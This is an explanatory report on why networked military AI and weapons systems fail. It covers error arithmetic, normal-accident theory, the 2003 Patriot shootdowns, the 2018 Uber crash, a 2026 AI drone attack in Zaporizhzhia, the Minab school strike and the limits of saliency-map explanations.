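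An air-defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres meets both criteria if no single authority buys and commands everything. A single missile does not, because its motor and sensor have no independent existence. Size and distance don't matter under Maier's definition, so a network that fits on one warship could still be a system of systems. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* lists four types, ranging from "virtual", with no central authority, to "directed", in which a central manager runs components that keep some independence. Maier classes military air defence as directed, but separate offices still buy the equipment and separate units operate it, sometimes in different services.

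Independence helps in war because it gives air-defence networks many fallback modes, down to a gunner working alone with binoculars. But the network's designers control little besides the connections, and Maier warns that "the greatest dangers are also at the interfaces". He traces many failed projects to developers who overestimated their control over how the parts would change.

### The arithmetic of joined parts

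Suppose the classifier, the fusion program, the ranking program and the munition's own target finder each do their job correctly 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all four are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If four connected parts are each right 95 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, nearly one target in five involves a mistake somewhere. Fewer than one attack in five would hit the wrong thing, because a later part may catch an earlier mistake. For example, the munition might find no launcher at the coordinates and turn away. If all four parts tended to fail on the same difficult vehicles, the chance that all were right could be as high as 95 per cent.

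Shared errors therefore do no harm to a chain of this kind, but they can make a check useless, as they do when two drones run the same classifier. Two different classifiers may share errors too. Suppose both classify each vehicle and the network acts only when they agree. If each is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If they learned from the same pictures, both could be wrong up to 5 per cent of the time. Real pairs probably fall between these figures. If the second classifier errs on 40 per cent of the vehicles that the first gets wrong, both are wrong 2 per cent of the time, eight times the figure for independent errors.

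A buyer can measure this overlap by running both classifiers on the same pictures and counting the errors they share. Two separate test reports, each with a score of 95 per cent, do not show how many errors the classifiers share. Classifiers with different designs may still share errors, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani found with their darkened images.

Data fusion can make a shared error look like strong evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vehicles on the road are military, and a classifier flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It flags 95 military vehicles and 45 civilian ones, so a flagged vehicle is military about 68 per cent of the time. A second, independent classifier of the same quality would also flag about 90 of the 95 military vehicles but only about two of the 45 civilian ones. When both flag a vehicle, it is military about 98 per cent of the time.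 But if the second classifier always gives the same answer as the first, the true figure stays at about 68 per cent, while a fusion program that assumes independence still calculates 98 per cent.

The number of ways systems can affect each other grows quickly as more are connected. Ten systems make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. If each system has two modes, such as automatic and manual, the ten have 2^10 = 1,024 joint states, and testing them all at one a day would take almost three years. Twenty such systems make 190 pairs and have more than a million joint states.

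Testers need fewer tests than this suggests if each fault depends on the modes of only two systems. By a standard result in combinatorics, six well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of modes for every pair of the ten systems. But those tests may miss a fault that appears only when three systems are in particular modes, and they cover only the weather, terrain and traffic on the days of testing.

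### Why approving the parts does not approve the whole

Testers who examine one component must assume what inputs it will get and how other machines will use its output. Those assumptions may be wrong once the component joins a network.

A software update to one system can easily make a connected system perform worse. Suppose a drone's classifier wrongly gives 40 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles a score above 0.5 for "military", and ten of those score above 0.85. A ranking program owned by another organisation puts a vehicle on the target list only if its score exceeds 0.85. Engineers then install a new classifier that makes 30 such errors instead of 40, but it tends to give higher scores, and 20 of its errors exceed 0.85. The new classifier does better on its makers' test and nobody has changed the ranking program, but the number of civilian vehicles on the target list has doubled. Neither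 that test nor a weapons review of the munition alone would reveal the change.

Feedback is a different problem, in which errors lead to more errors. Suppose the ranking program sends more drones to villages where drones have reported military vehicles before. If one drone sees 100 civilian vehicles a day and mislabels one, five drones over the same village may produce five false reports a day. The extra reports would lead the program to keep sending drones there. Seizovic, Thorpe and Goh describe such loops in battle management systems, the networks through which commands share a digital picture of the fighting. They write that interactions among the connected systems can combine to set off unpredictable feedback, with unwanted results. This is emergent behaviour, which appears in the connected whole but not when people examine the parts separately.

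Designers can make such effects smaller as well as larger. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, propose that engineers trace each possible failure through a diagram of who passes what to whom, looking for points that amplify or dampen it. In one of their examples, a light turns green above 50 per cent and red below it. If the reading hovers around 50, the light flickers, and so does anything that reacts to it. Engineers can steady the light by having it switch to green at 55 and back to red only at 45.

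Larwood and colleagues apply their method to an imaginary airport where an AI program suggests the order in which aircraft should land. If the suggestions keep changing or take too long to understand, a busy controller may start ignoring them all, including the good ones, or may accept them without understanding them. Testing the program by itself would not reveal either reaction. The paper gives only this one worked example and no measurements, so we don't yet know how many failures the method would find in a real network.

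Someone has to do this tracing, but it can easily go undone when the parts have several owners. The air force may be responsible for the drone, a contractor for the fusion program and the army for the munition, and each may truthfully certify its own part. Müller and colleagues call the people who connect the parts "integrators". Integrators have to tell developers how soldiers will actually use a system and make sure soldiers understand what its output means. But when something goes wrong, people usually blame a design fault or user error, so the integrators' work gets little attention.

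Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942, when American codebreakers suspected that "AF" stood for Midway in Japanese naval code. The codebreakers broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was low on water. Better codes alone would not have helped much if users kept repeating the same codeword for the same place. Müller and colleagues mainly discuss advice to leaders on whether to go to war, where nobody can check afterwards what would have happened otherwise. The integrator of a targeting network can check results more easily, because investigators can often establish what a weapon hit. Integrators also need a plan for switching off one part without bringing down the others, which Müller and colleagues recommend as protection against cascading failures.

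### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some technologies would have accidents however carefully people ran them. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where operators took a panel light to mean that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, classified technologies by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* describes interactive complexity as how complex the interfaces between parts are, and tight coupling as how easily events in one part affect the others. A post office is loosely coupled, since a late sack of letters can wait until tomorrow. A nuclear reactor is tightly coupled, and its parts also affect each other in ways that operators may not see or expect.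 When a technology has both properties, small faults can combine before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal", meaning inevitable rather than frequent.

By these measures a targeting network is complex, because one report can reach the target list by several routes. How tightly coupled it is depends largely on how people use it. If an officer has an hour to check each target, there is time to find a mistake, but if the list goes to weapons within seconds, there is almost no time. The same equipment could be safe enough for a planned strike on a depot but dangerous in a fast-moving battle.

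Perrow also argued that extra warnings and safeguards can cause accidents, because they make the technology more complicated. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Other researchers were more hopeful. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices they recommend, including constant vigilance and training, learning from near-misses as well as accidents, and using simulation to imagine how things could fail. On this view, accidents in complex technologies depend heavily on how people manage those technologies. The same article asks whether any set of practices works consistently or whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality".

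The dispute is hard to settle by counting accidents, because a supporter of Perrow can say of any safe organisation that its accident has not happened yet, and a supporter of the other side can say that any organisation that had an accident wasn't a high-reliability one. *Beyond Normal Accidents* criticises both theories and calls Perrow's "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what engineers can do. The carrier's lessons are also hard to apply to a weapons network in practice. A carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times in peacetime and sees its near-misses, while an air-defence crew may go years without a real attack and then face conditions that its exercises did not include.

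### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's computer told missiles from aircraft using rules written by people, not deep learning. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, reports that a contractor's engineer told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a missile-defence system of the 1970s. Hawley was an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns.

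The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The crew sent an identification signal, to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. It had about one minute to decide, and it fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

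The inquiry found eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit may have given no warning of it. Aircrew had a procedure for flying without the equipment, but could use it only if they knew the equipment had failed.

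The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around it. The inquiry thought this might also help explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The shipping delay may therefore have weakened a seemingly unrelated safeguard. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system.

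According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and found that the crew had followed its rules. The British inquiry agreed on both points but also treated the broad programmed criteria and the rules themselves as causes. This difference matters for prevention because repairing the Tornado's equipment would not have protected the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

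The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot missiles hit near Karbala on 2 April, killing its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile and told the command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery reported a missile heading towards it. The reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". They treated the three reports as independent evidence, although the reports may well have had a common cause. According to Central Command, the centre then ordered two launches.

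Hawley explains how the order may have come about. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check before anything fired. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But a battery in automatic mode fires at a missile track without further orders if a launcher is ready. One battery fired, and its interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

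A launcher would fire by itself only if it was both ready and in automatic mode. On standby it could not fire, and if it was ready but in semi-automatic mode, it would have waited for an operator. Testing the modes in combination or providing a clearer display could have shown the officers this. Hawley wrote from memory 14 years later, and his account of what the centre meant to order differs from Central Command's. If he is right, the precaution that commanders took after the first accident helped cause the second, much as Perrow would have predicted.

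A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success over the whole campaign, since the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It also found that the identification signals had performed very poorly, as they had in many earlier exercises. The links that should have let Patriot share data with radar aircraft and warships were, in its words, "simply not there". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and suited heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

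Even a very low error rate was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If Patriot had wrongly fired at one flight in 20,000, it would have shot at about two friendly aircraft. That error rate, 0.005 per cent, would look excellent in a test report. But there were only nine enemy missiles to engage, so two wrong engagements would make up 18 per cent of the total. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the same proportion for the campaign. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation may have been far lower.

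The Patriot case gives more support to the high-reliability researchers on whether the accidents were foreseeable. Hawley found that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, and that the Army had neither fully corrected the problem nor taught its crews about it. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions. The exact sequence involving the standby order would have been much harder to foresee. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles in the campaign, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the restriction would have left troops exposed if Iraq had fired again.

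The US Navy had a similar accident twenty-one years later. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* recounts how, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was sailing with and narrowly missed another aircraft. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* describes an investigation that found no single hardware fault responsible. It cites misidentification under pressure, weak data links and identification systems that, by one account, broke down an average of 11 times a day. A radar aircraft overhead might have corrected the mistake, but it was having radar problems at the time.

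### Can a swarm be reliable if its members are not?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and coordinate their movements with little or no central control. *The Interconnectedness of AI Systems*, Caprio's paper for Finabel, an organisation of European armies, compares swarms to flocks of birds, whose members follow simple rules without a leader. Caprio worries that a swarm on a reconnaissance mission might turn aggressive after losing communications. The scenario is hypothetical, and he describes research on emergent behaviour in AI systems as still at an early stage. For now, the Patriot inquiries are better evidence of how connected weapons fail than anything he reports about swarms.

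Emergent behaviour may also be an advantage. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo argues that a swarm can become more reliable as a whole while its individual drones become less predictable. Such a swarm would also be harder for enemies to defend against. He concludes that people who demand predictability should first decide whether they mean the drone or the swarm.

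The statistics support him for many tasks. Suppose 20 drones have to search a valley and any 12 can finish the job. If each drone has a 20 per cent chance of dropping out, independently of the others, the search succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. Nobody can predict which drones will drop out or which slopes each of the others will cover, but that hardly matters for a search.

A single drone's error matters more in an attack, because it can harm someone even if the swarm performs well on average. If each of 20 drones has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly attacking someone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. Adding drones makes the swarm more likely to complete its mission but also more likely to hit a civilian.

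Caprio suggests voting as a remedy. Suppose the 20 drones all see the same bus from different angles, each has a 2 per cent chance of mislabelling it as military, and the swarm may attack only if at least three label it military. If their errors are independent, three or more will be wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the designers add cueing, in which a drone that spots a military vehicle alerts the others, and they lower their own thresholds for detecting it. This helps them find a tank under trees, but suppose it also raises each drone's chance of mislabelling the bus from 2 to 30 per cent once any other drone has done so. The chance that at least one of the 20 drones mislabels the bus without being cued is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent, and after that at least two more will almost certainly do the same. The swarm would therefore vote to attack the bus about one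 time in three.

The figures in this example are invented. None of its parts is defective. Testers who examined them separately would measure a 2 per cent error rate in a single drone and find that the voting program counted correctly. They would discover the problem only by flying the drones together, with cueing on and buses on the road. Central control would not necessarily prevent this kind of failure. Maier notes that collapses have spread through the whole network in both the Internet, which has no central controller, and the telephone system, which is far more centralised. He adds that Internet engineers had to choose their settings carefully to avoid such collapses.

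## After a failure, can investigators find out why it happened?

Suppose an artillery shell bursts too early and injures the gun crew. Investigators collect the fragments and find a cracked spring in the fuze. They cool fifty springs from the same lot to the temperature on the morning of the accident, and five crack. The manufacturer discovers that a furnace ran too hot on the day it made the lot. The investigators now know why the shell failed, and the army withdraws every shell with a spring from that lot.

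Suppose the vehicle-sorting drone attacks the bread van that its network scored 0.94. Investigators recover the drone's computer and find nothing broken, since every weight has the value that training gave it. If the drone saved the picture, they can reproduce the mistake more exactly than any fault in a shell, because the same picture should produce the same score every time, but they learn nothing new by repeating it.

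### What investigators need

To run the network on the picture again, investigators need the exact version that was on the drone, because the next version might give the van a score of 0.20. They also need the threshold for attacking and the program that shrinks the camera's picture to 224 by 224 pixels. If the drone kept learning in the field, its network would no longer match the version number, so the drone would also have to save its weights.

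Investigators also need the picture the network saw. A log entry such as "military, 0.94, 10:42" records the mistake, but nobody can run it through a network. The pictures are easy to store. At one byte per number, each takes up 150,528 bytes, so two hours of video at 25 frames a second comes to about 27 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. But a loitering munition destroys its memory card when it detonates, and enemy jamming may prevent it from sending the pictures back first.

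Besides the network, the logs should cover what data the drone received from other systems, what the operator saw and did, and which mode each system was in. The mode mattered a great deal in the Patriot shootdowns. To find the cause of the error, investigators also need the training pictures and labels. The supplier usually holds those, so investigators depend on its cooperation, which they won't get if the weapon belongs to the enemy.

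### From the record to the cause

Once investigators have all of this, they can ask what the system did, which part of the input changed its output, and why training produced that response. Each question requires different evidence, although people often combine all three into "why did it fail?"

Records answer what the system did. The drone attacked the van because the van's score was above the threshold of 0.85.

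Investigators can alter the picture and run it through the network again to find out which part of the input mattered. Suppose the score falls from 0.92 to 0.30 when they paint out the van's roof rack, but doesn't change when they replace the muddy ground with tarmac. The rack apparently affected the score and the mud did not. But if either a rack or mud is enough to produce a high score, the score may fall only when investigators remove both. An edited picture may also look so strange that the strangeness itself changes the score, as may have happened with some of the radar images without clutter.

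Investigators would find it harder to establish why training produced the response. They might search the training pictures and find that 400 of the 410 vehicles with roof racks were military. This imbalance is a plausible cause, but it is only a correlation. Engineers could test it by balancing the pictures, retraining the network and checking whether the error disappears.

Retraining one network is not enough to show that the racks caused the error, because training starts from random weights and two networks trained on the same pictures can label a particular van differently. Suppose the engineers retrain ten networks on the original pictures and six mislabel the van. A single retraining would then have about a 40% chance of removing the error without any change to the pictures. If ten networks trained on the balanced pictures all label the van correctly, chance is a poor explanation,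 since the probability of this would be about one in 10,000 (0.4^10) if balancing had no effect. This would be good evidence that the racks were to blame, though the engineers still could not explain how the weights linked them to the wrong label.

An army at war is more likely to take a shortcut. Its engineers add 200 pictures of bread vans labelled "civilian", retrain the network once and check that it now gets bread vans right. But nobody has found out whether the network was reacting to the roof rack, so an ambulance with a similar rack might still score 0.94.

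### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's records.

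| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
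| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go next. It assumed an object labelled "other" was stationary and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, so neither prediction was right.

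The delay left the car too little distance to stop. It was travelling at about 20 metres a second and needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the braking limits Uber had set. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, but only about 22 metres away when the software predicted one. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second in an emergency, because the company worried about false alarms, and not to brake fully if braking could soften a collision but no longer prevent it.

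The investigators worked this out from the logs and Uber's rules for predicting paths, without any method for explaining a neural network. Uber gave them a comprehensive set of data, the exact software version and a playback of the sensor recordings. They checked Uber's figures for the car's movements against separate records in the car itself, a Volvo that Uber had modified, and the two agreed. They had to rely on Uber for the labels.

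The investigators did not need to know why the labels kept changing. The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, but that doesn't explain the order of the other labels. To learn why Herzberg was classified as a vehicle 4.2 seconds before impact and as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, someone would have had to examine the classifier and whatever data Uber had used to build it.

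Uber reduced the danger anyway by changing the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, which makes an unstable label less harmful whatever its cause. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and braked more than four seconds before impact. This was Uber's own claim, and the company had changed several things by then, so it doesn't show which change would have made the difference.

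Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that braking on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so a real car might have done worse.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. The NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. A complete explanation of the classifier would have added nothing to those findings.

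### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

The NTSB had a surviving car, a cooperative supplier and a crash site in its own country. Ukrainian investigators had much less to work with after a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on the attack. Ukrainian officers and the specialists who examined the wreckage believed that Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software had then chosen the exact target.

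Their suspicion began with the hardware. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that drones from this and other attacks in the region carried small Nvidia computers but no communication antennas. Without an antenna, a drone can't receive commands from a pilot. But as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, it could still be flying a route that someone programmed before launch. An explosion can also destroy an antenna, so a missing one is stronger evidence that a drone had no pilot if the drone didn't explode. New York Times journalists saw two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, both with Nvidia computers inside.

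A camera and a capable computer don't prove that a drone's software selected the target either, because both have other uses. Another Russian model, the V2U, reportedly navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which helps when jamming blocks satellite navigation. The Ukrainians also found terrain pictures at Zaporizhzhia, which could have served the same purpose. In many earlier drones, a person picked the target and the software only steered the last stretch.

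The code is better evidence. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia module in the wreckage with its object-recognition code still readable. According to Rzeczpospolita, experts concluded from the code that the Russians had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. A drone that only follows a route would not need this training.

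Even so, the code shows what the drone could look for, but not what it selected as a target on 6 July. The drone hit the wall of a building next to the petrol station. It may have selected a propane tank and missed, mistaken something on the building for a tank, or found no target and crashed. The published accounts describe the propane tanks only as the probable target. To learn more, investigators would need a log of the drone's detections in its last seconds or the images from its camera. If they have only the network, they could still film the same approach and run the network on the footage to see what it detects, though the light and angle would differ.

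The evidence also comes almost entirely from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed that the computer in a photograph was its product, but no outside body has published an examination of the code. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, said that if the findings were confirmed, this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. The most likely reading of the Ukrainian findings is that the drone chose its final target on its own, but why it hit that wall remains unknown.

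### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

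American staff were planning strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines many kinds of intelligence and recommends targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to help rank those targets. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had confirmed that his forces were using AI tools in the campaign, but Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* does not quote him on their use at Minab.

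Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial military inquiry found US forces were probably responsible for the strike. The Pentagon then began a full investigation but has not published it. The public knows about it mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose accounts appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

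By their account, the problem began with an old military record that still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite pictures had shown signs of a school for years. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but noted them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it ended up among those recommended for the first day.

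People had several chances to catch the error. But the order for a massive opening attack left little time, and Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why the staff expected this. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from any such team reviewed the site.

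The officials thus described over-reliance on AI, a problem with how people used the software, as one of several contributing factors. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Palantir, which has an obvious interest in denying fault, says there is no evidence its software was to blame and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data. It has since added checks for inconsistent intelligence to Maven, which suggests that the version used in February lacked them.

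In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Their duty to verify was the same whether the recommendation came from software or a person.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on 16 September. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives the subject as the implications of military AI for human rights, so the hearing was not an inquiry into the strike. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that outside witnesses discussed how to audit and reconstruct an AI system's recommendations, and that one spoke of the military's limited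 ability to tell whether AI had contributed to a strike. That warning is serious, but it does not establish what Maven did at Minab.

The public still does not know which AI components handled the site, what reasons, if any, Maven displayed for recommending it, or whether planners would have chosen it anyway. Investigators with access to the records could test some of this by correcting the site's classification to "school" and running the recommendations again. If the site then dropped off the list, the wrong classification would explain the recommendation. The software's training might not be at fault, because software meant to rank Revolutionary Guard facilities highly would have worked as intended on a false record. A planner working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake.

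The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. In early November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting.

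### Records without explanations

Traceability and explainability fail in different ways. The NTSB could reconstruct what Uber's software did at each moment but could not explain why it assigned the labels it did. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read some of the code, but no published record shows what the drone detected in its last seconds. At Minab, an explanation of Maven's recommendation might only have repeated the wrong classification. A record of where that classification came from and when anyone had last checked it could have led someone to the analyst's 2019 note.

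Engineers also have to arrange traceability before a failure. They can apply a better explanation method developed years later to an old mistake, but only if someone kept the picture and the version of the network that made it. Records help only the people who can see them, and the Pentagon's investigators may well know far more about Maven's part at Minab than Congress does.

In the bread van case, the army could use good records to find out within hours which other drones carry the same network, and ground them that day. But a commander who wanted to keep the drones flying and only forbid attacks on bread vans could not tell from those records whether the drones might also attack ambulances.

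## How far can current methods explain a neural network?

To find out whether the drones might also attack ambulances, engineers would need to know more about how the network arrives at its labels. Researchers have proposed many methods for studying this. Some mark the pixels that affected a score, some look for recognisable patterns inside the network, and some replace the network with a model that people can read.

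The US military funded some of the best-known work through a programme on explainable AI that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, its teams worked on software that classifies events in multimedia data and software that chooses actions for an autonomous system on simulated missions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017), the programme's first manager, listed what users want to know about a system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds or fails, when they can trust it and how to correct an error. The commander who worries about ambulances is asking when the system fails, but most explanation methods try to explain why it produced one particular output.

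An explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong. Suppose engineers find that the rule "muddy ground means military" gives the same label as the network on 97 of 100 pictures. The network may instead be reacting to roof racks that appear in the same pictures. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives a real example. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal record. An approximation can closely match a model's outputs without matching its calculation, so a test of fidelity has to check more than the outputs.

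### Heatmaps from gradients

A gradient heatmap comes from nearly the same calculation that an attacker uses to find small pixel changes that fool a network:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here S is the score for "military" and x is again the picture as a list of numbers. The result is a list of the same length, in which each number shows how much the score would change if one pixel value increased slightly. Software then colours the pixels with the largest effects.

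A gradient-based saliency map shows only which pixels would change the network's score if they changed slightly. It can therefore miss a feature that is essential to the score. For example, a network might measure the evidence for a turret as t and give a score equal to t, up to a maximum of one. If t is 2, the score is one, and changing t slightly doesn't affect it. The gradient is zero, so the map doesn't show the turret, even though the score would fall to zero without it.

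A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a blank picture, x̄, and averaging the gradients on the way to the real one:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, t rises from 0 to 2 as α rises from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the range and 0 for the second, so its average is ½ and the turret gets 2 × ½ = 1, the whole score. But the result depends on which picture counts as blank. If it is black, then x − x̄ is zero for every black pixel, and a black gun barrel gets no credit however much it affected the label.

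Rudin illustrates her objection to heatmaps with a photograph of a Siberian husky. One map marks the evidence that the picture shows a husky, another marks the evidence that it shows a transverse flute, and the two look essentially the same. They show which part of the picture mattered but not how the network used it. Rudin adds that researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label would look just as convincing.

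The problem can be worse with the drone's two labels. Its scores for "military" and "civilian" add up to one, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. A map coloured only by the size of each effect would therefore be identical for both labels. Engineers can avoid this by using different colours for pixels that raise the score and pixels that lower it, but an operator would still see only that the roof rack counted towards "military", not why.

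### Testing heatmaps on random networks

Until 2018, researchers often judged heatmaps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network's training at all. They took a network that recognises objects and animals in photographs and replaced its trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. A network with random weights can't recognise birds, so a map that explains why the trained network recognised a bird should change when the weights are replaced.

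Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept giving almost the same map of the bird while more and more of the network was made random. Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map. With integrated gradients, people could still make out the bird after much of the network was random, because the method multiplies the gradients by the picture. But its map stopped distinguishing pixels that raised the score from those that lowered it almost as soon as the top layers became random.

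In a second test, the team trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels of more than 95 per cent of these pictures but did no better than guesswork on new ones. When Guided Backpropagation was applied to such a network, it still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and learns nothing from data. An engineer who saw the outline of a tank on the drone's heatmap might conclude that the network had recognised the tank, when the method would have outlined it anyway.

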